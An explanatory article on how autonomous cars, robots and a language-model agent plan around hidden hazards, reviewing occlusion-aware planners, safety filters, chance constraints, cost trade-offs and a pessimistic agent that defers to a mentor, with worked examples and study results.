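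A developer also has to decide which phantoms the planner should account for. A phantom that would hit the car on its current course may be harmless if the car can avoid it by braking gently. Tan and colleagues therefore search for the hidden vehicle that leaves the car worst off when the car responds as well as it can. In six of their eight scenes, they found a vehicle that would hit the car on its original plan but that the car could still avoid. In the other two, their search found no law-abiding hidden vehicle that would cause a collision.

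### Probabilities from maps and from other drivers

A belief state can include the possibility that nobody is there, which a set cannot weigh against the others. The difficulty is where to get the number. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the car-parts maker ZF and the Technical University of Munich, take it partly from a map. Their planner gives each phantom a probability of emerging,

$$P_a = \min\left(P_{\text{env}} + P_{\text{FoV}},\; 1\right)$$

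$$P_{\text{env}} = \max\left(K\,\frac{D - d_r}{D},\; 0\right), \qquad P_{\text{FoV}} = \frac{u}{L} \quad (0 < u < L)$$

The probability starts at $K$, which depends on the type of place, such as a crossing or bus stop, and falls to zero as the distance $d_r$ between the phantom and that place approaches a cut-off $D$. The second term is the chance that somebody appears as the car's view opens up by $u$ metres, if the developer expects one road user in every $L$ metres of hidden path.

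With illustrative values of $K = 0.3$, $D = 20$ m and $L = 40$ m, the first term for a phantom 5 m from a crossing is 0.3 × 15/20 = 0.225. If the view opens up by 2 m, the second term adds 0.05, for a total of 0.275. An equally hidden spot far from any crossing gets only 0.05.

The planner then uses these probabilities to simulate many possible futures. In each one, it randomly draws whether the phantom emerges, tries different accelerations, and records the reward. It builds a tree from the results and uses it to pick the best next action. Zhang and colleagues compared this planner in simulation with one that could see everything and one that assumed every phantom would emerge at top speed.

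| Scene | What was hidden | Map-based planner | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Two pedestrians behind a parked vehicle | Crept forward, stopped for them, then drove on | Never drove on |
| Bus stop | A passenger crossing in front of the bus | Avoided the passenger, then continued slowly | Never drove on |
| Junction without signals | A car behind a moving truck | Slowed to look, then turned after the car had passed | Turned, but more cautiously |

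The worst-case planner made no progress because it could never see enough to rule out another pedestrian. The tests show that the map-based planner can avoid this deadlock, but three scripted scenes are too few to estimate how often it would hit someone.

The planner's probabilities are also hard to interpret as real-world frequencies. It draws once per time step to decide whether a phantom emerges, and its steps lengthen from half a second to two seconds as it plans further ahead. At a probability of 0.225 per draw, a phantom has a 64% chance of emerging during the first two seconds, which contain four draws, but only a 22.5% chance during a two-second step near the end of the plan. The planner also penalizes hitting a phantom a tenth as much as hitting a real road user, so it discounts the phantom twice. A reviewer who checked only the probability would overestimate the weight the planner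 gives to the danger.

Other developers deliberately set this probability low. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a lower prior for a hidden vehicle to avoid overly cautious driving. This mixes a belief about the world with a preference about how the car should behave. It would be clearer to base the prior only on how likely a hidden vehicle is, and to adjust the penalty or the acceptable risk separately.

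The same paper offers a better source of evidence in the behaviour of visible drivers. If a car in the next lane brakes for no apparent reason, its driver may have seen a pedestrian hidden from the planner behind a van. In the terms used earlier, the other driver's behaviour raises $d$ above zero for a place the car's own sensors can't reach. *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* trains a neural network to predict where hidden road users are likely to be and how they might move, so that a planner can sample from its predictions. It also reports that earlier learned models of this kind were difficult to combine with a planner.

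Probabilistic methods can greatly reduce collisions. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2018) uses road layouts to forecast the risk from unseen vehicles. On junctions from real maps with up to five other vehicles, its method had a collision rate 4.8 times lower than a baseline's. But such methods don't guarantee that there will be no collisions, and sampling makes rare dangers especially easy to miss. If the probability that a pedestrian is present is one in a thousand and the planner samples 1,000 possible versions of the scene, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the pedestrian. The planner would then act as if no pedestrian could be there. A developer can force rare cases into the sample and reduce their weight to compensate, but only for cases that somebody has listed.

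### An explicit belief for a language-model agent

A language-model agent usually works from a growing log of its actions and the replies to them. It has to infer the hidden state from that text every time it chooses an action, and rewording or reordering the log can change its choice even if the evidence is the same. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) moves this inference into a separate program of under 400 lines. The program stores a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Instead of the log, the model receives only the updated probabilities and a fixed description of the task, and it returns one action.

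For example, suppose a payment request has timed out, and 60% of such payments have gone through in the past. The agent checks the payment's status at a point when the provider has usually listed half of all completed payments, and finds nothing. The engine would lower the probability that the money moved to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. A model that read "no payment found" in a log might treat the payment as failed and send it again.

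Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that an agent built this way responds the same way to any two histories that imply the same probabilities, apart from random variation in the model's output. The proof doesn't show that the model chooses well, so they tested the engine with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared the engine with the same model acting on the latest observation alone, and with a version that kept a written summary of its beliefs.

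The first test was the Tiger problem, with 40 episodes per agent. Both comparison agents always opened a door immediately and found the treasure in 32 episodes (80%). The agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and succeeded in 38 (95%). Waiting was right because opening a door after one report loses money on average. However, when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same configuration over 25 episodes, the agent succeeded in only 21 (84%), hardly better than the comparison agents. The written summary was also a weak baseline. Its recorded belief stayed at fifty-fifty, the value the evaluation assigned whenever it could not extract probabilities from the text.

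In the second test, the agent attacked a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure. Scans missed 15% of vulnerable machines and wrongly flagged 10% of secure ones. The abstract reports better returns in both tests, but the detailed results don't support this. The average return was 7.87 with the written summary, −2.80 with the engine and −5.40 with no memory, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped too much to rank the three agents. The engine made the model's choices somewhat more consistent than the written summary did, but used about a third more text per episode.

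Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare the engine with six alternatives but had the resources to test only these two. They left out the agents that reason step by step or keep a full log, which are closest to how people now use language models. The experiments therefore can't show whether a current model would benefit from the engine. The engine's clearest advantage is that an operator can inspect the belief at every step and see which observation changed it.

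Somebody has to give the engine the possible states, the effects of each action and the reliability of each observation. For a software agent, the measured delays in the tool inventory can provide some of those figures. The number of states is a harder limit. Six machines with two conditions each have 64 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, which the engine would need an approximate method to track. Leaving out a state is worse than estimating its probability poorly, because the probability of an omitted state stays at zero. If the list contains only "paid" and "not paid", the engine cannot represent a payment that the provider has accepted but is holding for review. The engine logs any observation that is impossible under its model, which can expose a missing state. But a held payment may produce the same empty status reply as a failed one, and then the log would contain no warning.

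## Choosing a movement that is safe whatever is hidden

Once a system has bounds on what a blind spot could contain, it can look for a movement that is acceptable in every case. Drivers have long had a simple rule for this, which is to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see is clear. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells drivers in fog to be able to "pull up well within the distance you can see clearly". The Hong Kong Transport Department gives much the same advice for all conditions. Planners for cars and robots build on this rule, and most of what they add handles hidden things that move.

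### Stopping within the clear distance

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$, begins to brake after a delay $t$, and then slows down at rate $a$. It covers $vt$ during the delay and $v^2/(2a)$ while braking. If the next $r$ metres are visibly clear, the car can stop before hitting something that stands just beyond them as long as

$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le r$$

The highest speed that satisfies this is $v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ar}$.

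In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg and colleagues simulate a car approaching a crest, where the view ahead shrinks to 15 m. The car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the rule allows about 11.3 m/s (25 mph). At its target speed of 15 m/s, the car would need 25.5 m to stop, with 3 m for the delay and 22.5 m for braking. If it kept to that speed and a stationary vehicle came into view 15 m ahead, it would hit the vehicle at about 10 m/s.

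The safe speed depends heavily on the conditions:

| Change to the crest example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3 m/s |
| Brakes half as effective, as on a slippery road | 8.2 m/s |
| Delay of 2.5 s, as for a human driver surprised at night | 5.0 m/s |
| Hidden vehicle approaching at 5 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

The last row needs a longer formula because the basic rule only covers things that stand still. A vehicle approaching at speed $w$ travels $w(t + v/a)$ while the car is stopping, and the clear distance has to include that. The rule is also based only on the view along the lane, so it would not necessarily have slowed the Waymo in Santa Monica, where the child came from the side.

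### Planning with a fallback ready

A *fallback* is an action, such as braking to a stop, that a system keeps available in case the hidden possibility turns out to be real. *Contingency planning* means choosing the main plan and its fallback together. The planner that Nyberg and colleagues built does this afresh every 0.2 seconds:

1. It builds a tree of candidate motions. From the car's present state it generates 128 speed profiles, some ending at different speeds and others reaching the target speed at different times. It then extends these from their end points until the tree has five levels and covers 5 seconds.
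2. It applies the "hope" condition, which rejects any candidate that would hit a visible road user moving as predicted. For this check, the planner supposes that nobody comes out of the hidden area.
3. It applies the "prepare" condition. From the end of each candidate, the car must still have a fallback that avoids every place another road user could have reached by then, including hidden ones. The fallback in the crest test is to brake as hard as possible after a delay of one cycle.
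4. It prunes the tree. The planner sorts the surviving candidates at each level into 32 groups by speed and keeps the cheapest in each. The cost rises with jerky motion and with distance from the target speed. Without pruning, five levels of 128 choices would give about 34 billion sequences.
5. It picks the cheapest sequence that reaches the last level. If none does, the car carries out the fallback that it found in the previous cycle.

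The deeper levels of the tree take account of what the car will have seen by then. If nobody has appeared after another second of driving, the car will have seen more empty road, and a fallback starting at that point only has to avoid what could still be hidden. A planner that ignored future observations would have to slow down more. But the car has to drive the first stretch before it can make those observations, so the software checks that stretch and its fallback together against everything other road users could do from the present moment.

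The guarantee carries over from one cycle to the next because the car never starts a motion without a checked fallback at its end. In the next cycle, the planner either finds a new motion with its own fallback or uses the existing fallback. The existing fallback still works because the planner tested it against every movement other road users could make, and they have since made one of those movements. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

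This argument assumes that the car starts in a safe state and that its brakes work as modelled. Because it relies on tracking hidden traffic, it also assumes that everybody stays within the limits set by traffic rules and that the car detects everything in its line of sight.

To see what planning ahead adds, they compared three versions of the planner at the crest. The first checked only visible objects. The second added a *safety filter*, which overrides the planner's chosen action when it would leave no safe fallback. The third was the full method.

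| Planner | Clear road beyond the crest | Stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Checks visible objects only | Stays close to the target speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Same, with a safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 s, then accelerates rapidly until the filter intervenes again | Stops just in time |
| Plans ahead for hidden vehicles | Slows down early, so the filter never has to intervene | Stops in time |

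The filter alone prevented the collision, but it produced an emergency stop on an empty road. The planner did not account for the filter and kept commanding the target speed, so the filter had to brake once the visible road was no longer than the car's stopping distance.

The crest test was simulated in a single lane, with all other traffic ahead of the car and the hidden vehicle standing still. The real crashes that Nyberg and colleagues cite as motivation were harder because all three involved traffic at junctions, where steering and timing matter as well as speed. In October 2023, a Waymo in San Francisco collided with a car that had been hidden by a city bus, and in February 2024 another hit a cyclist hidden behind a delivery truck. In April 2024, in Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle that was turning left across a Waymo's path. The crest test supports the claim that planning ahead avoids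 sudden braking, but it doesn't show how well the planner would handle those cases.

### Model predictive control with a terminal stop

A small robot going round a corner can also protect itself by taking a wider path. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) uses *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans a short sequence of movements, carries out only the first, then plans again with new sensor data. In the simulations, each plan has ten steps of 0.1 seconds.

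The software assumes that a person could be anywhere along the edge of the hidden area and could move in any direction at up to a set speed. It surrounds that edge with a zone that grows at each planned step. If the assumed speed is 0.5 m/s, the zone extends 5 cm after one step and 50 cm after ten.

Let $z_k$ be the robot's planned position and heading at step $k$, and let $g(z_k)$ be zero or less when the robot is clear of all obstacles and of the zone at that step. The plan must satisfy two constraints:

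$$\|z_k - z_{k-1}\|\; g(z_k) \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_N = z_{N-1}$$

The first factor in the left-hand constraint is how much the robot's position and heading change during the step, which is never negative. If the robot is moving, $g$ must be zero or less, so the robot must be clear of the zone. If it isn't moving, the product is zero and the constraint holds even when the zone reaches the robot. The right-hand constraint requires every plan to end with the robot stopped.

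Together, these constraints mean that the controller can always find a plan if it found one at the start. After carrying out the first step of a valid plan, it can keep the remaining steps and add a step of standing still at the end. The remaining steps are still valid because a new sensor reading can only narrow down where a person might be, and the added step is valid because the robot isn't moving. Engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. The robot doesn't normally stop, because it replaces each plan before reaching the end.

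Firoozi and colleagues tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, fitted with a lidar. A second robot approached from behind a corner. With an ordinary controller that ignored hidden areas, the TurtleBot cut the corner and the two collided. With OA-MPC, it took a wider turn and both reached their goals. In a simulated course with several obstacles, planning with OA-MPC took 0.037 seconds on average, compared with 0.023 for the ordinary controller. The longest it took was 0.061 seconds, which fits within the 0.1 seconds between steps. The robot kept further from the hidden areas when the assumed speed was higher.

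The hardware test shows that the method works in a scene built to require it, but not how often it would fail. The robot model in these tests also has no momentum. The controller sets the speed directly, so the plan can go from 2 m/s to zero in a single step. A small, slow robot can come close to that, but one that braked at 1 m/s² would need 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. A developer adapting the method for a car would have to model braking, and the terminal stop would then include the stopping distance.

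### Filtering any controller's commands

Both planners build safety into the way they choose a route or speed. A developer who already has a controller, perhaps a neural network whose choices are hard to predict, may prefer to leave it alone and check its commands. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review three ways to do this. All of them simulate a *backup policy*, a simple manoeuvre known to bring the machine to safety, but they use the result differently:

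- *Model Predictive Shielding* simulates one more control interval under the normal controller, followed by the backup. If that is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the machine switches to the backup.
- *gatekeeper* makes the same check but searches for the longest time it could follow the normal controller before switching.
- A *backup control barrier function* adjusts the command by the smallest amount that keeps the backup safe.

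All three can be over-cautious, because they may reject a command if the backup would fail after it, even when the normal controller would have stayed safe. Suppose a car 4.5 m long is travelling at 10 m/s and is 12 m from a side road's traffic lane, which is 4 m wide. With the braking figures from the crest, it needs exactly 12 m to stop. If it kept going, it would clear the lane in 2.05 seconds, and hidden traffic would need at least 3 seconds to get there. Going on is safe, but if the car waited one more interval before braking, it would stop with its front in the lane. Model Predictive Shielding would therefore stop the car now. gatekeeper would let it cross first and brake afterwards, if the road beyond was clear. The review proves that gatekeeper leaves the normal command unchanged wherever Model Predictive Shielding does, and in some other cases too.

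OcclusionCBF applies the barrier-function method to hidden traffic. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, had explained the underlying method step by step, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, extended it to areas that a robot can't see. At each moment the filter simulates the backup for a short time $T$ and calculates how far it would stay from anyone who might come out. In simplified form, the margin $s$ seconds ahead is

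$$m(s) = D(s) - r_{\text{col}} - \bar{v}\,s$$

where $D(s)$ is the distance from the hidden area's present edge to where the backup would put the robot, $r_{\text{col}}$ allows for the sizes of the robot and the obstacle, and $\bar{v}$ is the highest speed a hidden obstacle can have. The filter then picks the command $u$ closest to the controller's own command $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$\min_{u} \; \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot m(u) \ge -\alpha(m)$$

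Here $\dot m$ is the rate at which the margin for a given future moment changes, and $\alpha$ is a function that rises with the margin. Suppose $\alpha(m)$ equals $m$ per second. A margin of 2 m may then shrink at up to 2 m/s, but a margin of 0.2 m may shrink at only 0.2 m/s. The robot can approach a corner quickly at first but must use up the margin more slowly as it shrinks, so the margin never drops below zero. The same kind of constraint requires the backup to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe.

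Kim and colleagues prove that the backup's own command always satisfies these constraints, so the filter always has at least one command to choose. The proof requires hidden obstacles to stay within the assumed speed and the robot's state to pass the safety check again each time new sensor data changes the map of hidden areas. The filter can't ensure the second condition by itself. If another robot drives past and creates a new blind spot close by, the backup that was safe a moment ago may fail the new check. The software also checks only a finite number of future moments, and Kim and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't rule out violations between those moments.

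They tested the filter in a simulated 30 m × 30 m area full of moving obstacles that hid one another. The robot had a top speed of 1 m/s and could see 10 m. They ran 100 random scenes for each number of obstacles, using two robot models, one that steers like a wheeled robot and one that can move in any direction but has to accelerate and brake. A run succeeded if the robot visited all its waypoints without a collision and the controller always found a permitted command.

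In the most crowded scenes, OcclusionCBF succeeded in 86% of runs with the steering robot (30 obstacles) and 70% with the braking robot (50 obstacles). It had the highest success rate at every density among the methods that enforced all their constraints strictly. It took at most 4.5 milliseconds per decision on average, while OA-MPC took 69 to 187. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that OA-MPC was at a disadvantage because its original form assumes that the objects blocking the view don't move.

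In 14% and 30% of those runs, the robot collided or the filter found no permitted command, although the theorem rules out both when its conditions hold. So either the conditions failed in some of these scenes or the software departed from the mathematics. Letting the filter violate the constraint on the end of the backup, at a penalty, improved the braking robot's results in the denser scenes, even though that version has no proof.

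Kim and colleagues also tested a TurtleBot at a crossing where a wall hid a second TurtleBot. A filter that ignored hidden traffic reacted too late, and the robots collided. OcclusionCBF steered the first robot away from the wall before the second came into view, and the first robot reached its goal.

### What "guaranteed" covers

**Hidden people may move faster than assumed.** OA-MPC's simulations assumed hidden people moving at 0.3 to 0.6 m/s, and the benchmark for OcclusionCBF assumed 1 m/s. If the assumed speed is 0.5 m/s, a person walking at 1.5 m/s could be a metre outside OA-MPC's zone after one second. The robot might still stop in time once it detected the person, but the proof would no longer guarantee it. If the developer raised the assumed speed to 1.5 m/s, the zone would take two-thirds of a second to spread across the 1 m wide track in OA-MPC's corner simulation.

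A car can still crash if its software misses an object or detects it late. At the crest, a car travelling at 11.3 m/s has just enough room to stop if its software detects a stationary vehicle at 15 m. If the software detects the vehicle at 12 m, about a quarter of a second later, the car hits it at 5.5 m/s. A safety filter doesn't correct this if it relies on the same perception software as the planner. In the Cruise collision, a filter that used the software's wrong record of where the woman was would have had no basis for blocking the pull-over manoeuvre.

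**When stopping is dangerous.** The crest simulation has no traffic behind the car. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 11.3 m/s, a driver behind who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 28 m to avoid a collision. OA-MPC counts a plan as safe even if a pedestrian walks into the robot after it has stopped. Firoozi and colleagues argue that serious injury is then unlikely and that the pedestrian would be at fault. That may be reasonable for a small robot in a corridor, but it doesn't cover a car that stops on a railway crossing or in the path of a lorry.

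A fallback can instead take the machine somewhere known to be safe. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, keep a robot within areas from which it can return to a designated safe region in a limited time. A neural network estimates those areas quickly as the robot discovers obstacles, and the software tests the estimate on randomly chosen starting points to give a guarantee with a stated probability of failure. Retreating requires a much longer sensor range than stopping, because the robot must already have detected every obstacle it could meet on the way. Their simulated robot has a top speed of about 1 m/s and may take up to 8 seconds to retreat, so its sensors must reach about 8.2 m. The method also treats obstacles as stationary once the robot has found them, so it doesn't deal with a person who walks into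 the escape route.

A planner that insists on certainty sometimes can never move, as happened to the worst-case planner in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the probability of a collision over a set period. Its constraint resembles the one in OcclusionCBF, but uses the probability of staying safe instead of the distance margin. That probability may fall while it is well above $1-\epsilon$, but if it drops below that level, the car must choose actions that raise it again. The software estimates the probability by simulating the junction many times, with pedestrians who behave randomly and a car that brakes whenever one comes into view, and counting the runs without a collision. The limit therefore holds only if the simulated pedestrians step out as often and as suddenly as real ones do.

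## Deciding how much caution is worth its cost

A worst-case planner freezes more often in some scenes than in others. In the simulations in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, the planner never hit anybody, but it froze in 70% of runs in one scene and 97.8% in another. It nearly always got through the other three scenes, but took about 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as a planner that ignored hidden traffic.

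Developers can get such a car moving by leaving unreasonable behaviour out of the hidden set, by accepting a stated probability of harm, or by weighing expected harm against delay. In each case somebody has to choose a number that the mathematics doesn't provide.

### Assuming that hidden people behave reasonably

Let $H_R$ be the hidden behaviour that counts as reasonably foreseeable. The car may take action $a$ only if

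$$\text{collision}(a, h) = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in H_R$$

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, works this way. Its best-known formula gives the gap that a car must keep behind another:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

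The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car responds after a delay $\rho$, during which it may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$, which is the assumption about somebody else's behaviour.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a_{\max} = 2$ m/s² and $b_{\min} = 5$ m/s². If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the gap must be 19.3 m. If the developer assumes nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², the required gap falls to 14.6 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following RSS do not collide in the lengthwise direction, but such a proof holds only if cars stay within the assumed braking limits.

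For a pedestrian behind a van, the corresponding limits are on how fast people move and where they step out. If the van's edge is 1.5 m from the car's path, a walker at 1.5 m/s reaches the path in one second and a child running at 4 m/s reaches it in less than 0.4 seconds. The car can therefore drive faster if the developer leaves running children out of $H_R$.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. That is a reason for a regulator or standards body to set the limits, rather than a manufacturer, which gains from narrow ones.

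Human drivers make similar assumptions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, found that a simulated driver who considers every physically possible movement of other vehicles becomes overly cautious. In their model, the driver therefore assumes that other vehicles will follow the rules until one visibly stops doing so. This works when an oncoming car begins to drift across the line, but a child behind a van gives no such warning before stepping out, so the driver's assumption has to be right in advance.

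### Capping the probability of harm

The limit that Wang and colleagues place on the probability of a collision is a *chance constraint*. A planner with such a constraint looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the most progress among those that satisfy

$$P(\text{harm within time } T \mid b, \pi) \le \epsilon$$

where $b$ is the belief state. The number to choose is $\epsilon$, and it means little without the period or distance it covers. One in a million sounds strict, but if it applies to each parked van and a fleet passes two million vans a day, it permits two collisions a day. A regulator could set a limit per million miles and leave the developer to divide it among manoeuvres.

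The constraint also doesn't distinguish between levels of risk below the cap. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, it gives a planner no reason to take half a second longer to cut the risk from 0.9 in a million to 0.1 in a million. If the developer makes $\epsilon$ very small, there may be no way forward that satisfies the constraint, and the car freezes again.

### The break-even probability

Minimising expected cost takes account of those small savings. If $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ when the true state is $s$, the planner picks

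$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\, C(s,a)$$

Somebody now has to put delay and injury on the same scale. Take a car that can either keep its speed past a row of parked cars or slow down. Let $p$ be the probability that a person steps out so late that the car would hit them at its usual speed. If that happens, the average harm is $L_{\text{fast}}$ at the usual speed and $L_{\text{slow}}$ at the lower one. Slowing down costs $c$ in delay every time. The expected cost is $p L_{\text{fast}}$ for keeping speed and $c + p L_{\text{slow}}$ for slowing, so slowing pays when

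$$p > p^* = \frac{c}{L_{\text{fast}} - L_{\text{slow}}}$$

The following figures are assumptions for illustration:

- Slowing from 17 to 10 mph past six parked cars (36 m) takes 4 seconds longer, including braking and speeding up again.
- The car delays one person, whose time is worth $18 an hour, so $c$ is 2 cents.
- Slowing reduces the average harm by $200,000 per event, a figure that blends many minor injuries with a few grave ones.

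The break-even probability is then $0.02 / $200,000, or one in ten million. That probability doubles if another driver is stuck behind, or falls to one in a hundred million if the harm avoided is $2 million.

A company that counts only its own liability may set the harm figure too low, because the injured person bears much of the loss. One objection to the whole method is that it lets small savings of time for many passengers outweigh a serious injury to one child who gains nothing from the trip. A developer who accepts that objection could cap the risk to any one person and minimise expected cost within that cap.

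### When nobody knows the rate

The rate of rare events is usually the least certain number in the calculation. With the same assumptions, a million approaches would give these results:

| True rate of events | Cost of delay | Harm avoided | Net benefit of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $20,000 | $2,000 | −$18,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 1 in 1 million | $20,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 |
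| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,980,000 |

Slowing unnecessarily loses at most $20,000, while failing to slow can lose far more. Suppose an engineer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one in a hundred million or one in a million. Expected cost depends on the ordinary average of these rates, which is about one in two million. That is above the break-even rate of one in ten million, so slowing down is clearly better. If the engineer used the geometric midpoint instead, which is exactly the break-even rate, they would wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

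A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet passes a million such rows without an event, the true rate could still be three in a million, because a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of the same record. The fleet would need to pass about 30 million rows without an event to bring that upper limit down to the break-even point. If it had one event in ten million passes, the 95% range for the true rate would be roughly one in 400 million to one in 1.8 million, which includes the break-even point.

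### Planning for the worst plausible world

All of these calculations assume that the planner's model includes whatever goes wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that doubts the model itself. It has a probability for each of many *world-models*, which are complete theories of how actions lead to observations and rewards, and it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

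1. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any model in the set predicts.
3. It prefers the policy whose lowest prediction is highest:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

4. It may hand the decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better there than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, the agent defers. It also defers if its own worst case is zero.

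Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for an untried action. A familiar action earns 0.5 under all of them. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first two models, so the untried action has a worst case of 0.8 and the agent takes it. With $\beta = 0.98$, the agent also considers the third model, so the worst case falls to 0 and the agent chooses the familiar action. The untried action has an expected reward of 0.866, so the extra caution lowers the expected reward by 0.366.

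Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event $E$ that hasn't happened before. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, provided that its class of models is rich enough to detect the event and includes the truth. Rearranged slightly, the bound is

$$P(\text{agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If $\beta$ is high enough, that model stays in the set, and any policy that would cause $E$ gets a worst case of zero.

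The designer chooses $\beta$, but the bound can require an extreme value. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. When planning, the agent then has to account for theories that are almost certainly false. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led actions beforehand could raise the weight on the true model, which would allow a less extreme $\beta$.

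Pessimism also discourages exploration, so the agent cannot learn without the mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but the proof does not show how long either takes. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models. The theorem covers any unprecedented event, including good ones. It offers no protection against harm that has already happened once, so it would not stop an agent from repeating a mentor's collision.

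Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent is best read as a proof that caution about unforeseen failures is possible in principle. A developer could borrow the idea by having a car plan against several rival models of how pedestrians behave, but the theorem would not apply to that car.

### How much safety a delay buys

*Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* provides an early measurement of the trade-off. Its planner calculates a risk score $r$ for places where hidden road users could reach the car's path, and turns it into a speed limit:

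$$v_{\text{limit}} = v_{\max} - (v_{\max} - v_{\min})\,\frac{r - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} \qquad (c_{\min} \le r \le c_{\max})$$

Above $c_{\max}$ the limit stays at $v_{\min}$. The developer chooses both thresholds and both speeds. A $v_{\min}$ above zero prevents the car from freezing, because the car then takes some risk however high the score is.

The study simulated each of five scenes 500 times. Every scene included a hidden, moving road user, so the collision rates below apply only when one is present.

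| Scene | Ignoring hidden traffic | Risk-based speed limit | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% collisions, 14.2 s | 6.0%, 20.6 s | 0%, 31.5 s, froze in 70% |
| 2 | 0.6%, 15.0 s | 0.2%, 16.8 s | 0%, 27.3 s, froze in 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6%, 8.8 s | 1.4%, 13.0 s | 0%, 21.6 s |
| 4 | 1.2%, 11.1 s | 0.4%, 17.4 s | 0%, 27.6 s |
| 5 | 24.0%, 12.6 s | 10.0%, 13.8 s | 0%, 30.3 s, froze in 97.8% |

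The study's headline result is that crossing took 1.48 times as long and collisions fell by a factor of up to 6.14. Both figures come from scene 3. In scene 4, the car took 1.57 times as long for a threefold reduction in collisions. In scene 5, it took only 1.10 times as long but still crashed in one run in ten. The threefold reduction in scene 2 was only a drop from three collisions to one.

Combining these results with the break-even calculation shows that the cost of preventing a collision varies widely from place to place. Suppose a hidden road user is on a collision course in one of every 100,000 crossings, and the car takes the extra time on all of them. In scene 3, an extra 4.2 seconds prevents 7.2 collisions per 100 crossings where such a road user is present. That comes to about 1,600 hours of delay per collision prevented, or $29,000 at $18 an hour. In scene 4, it comes to nearly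 22,000 hours, or about $394,000. A single rule for all junctions would therefore make the car too cautious at some and not cautious enough at others.

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) has newer figures. Its simulations varied the car's initial belief that a hidden pedestrian was present, with the other settings fixed:

| Initial belief | Collisions | Time to pass | Smallest time to collision |
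|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 6.45 s | 1.38 s |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 6.95 s | 1.32 s |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 8.19 s | 2.04 s |

The first half-second of delay removed most of the collisions. The next 1.2 seconds gave the car a larger margin but brought no measurable further reduction in collisions. The 3.3% has an uncertainty of about 1.6 percentage points, so a small further benefit could have gone undetected. The sharp change between probabilities of 0 and 0.2 suggests that, at least in this scene, giving the pedestrian some probability matters more than getting the probability exactly right.

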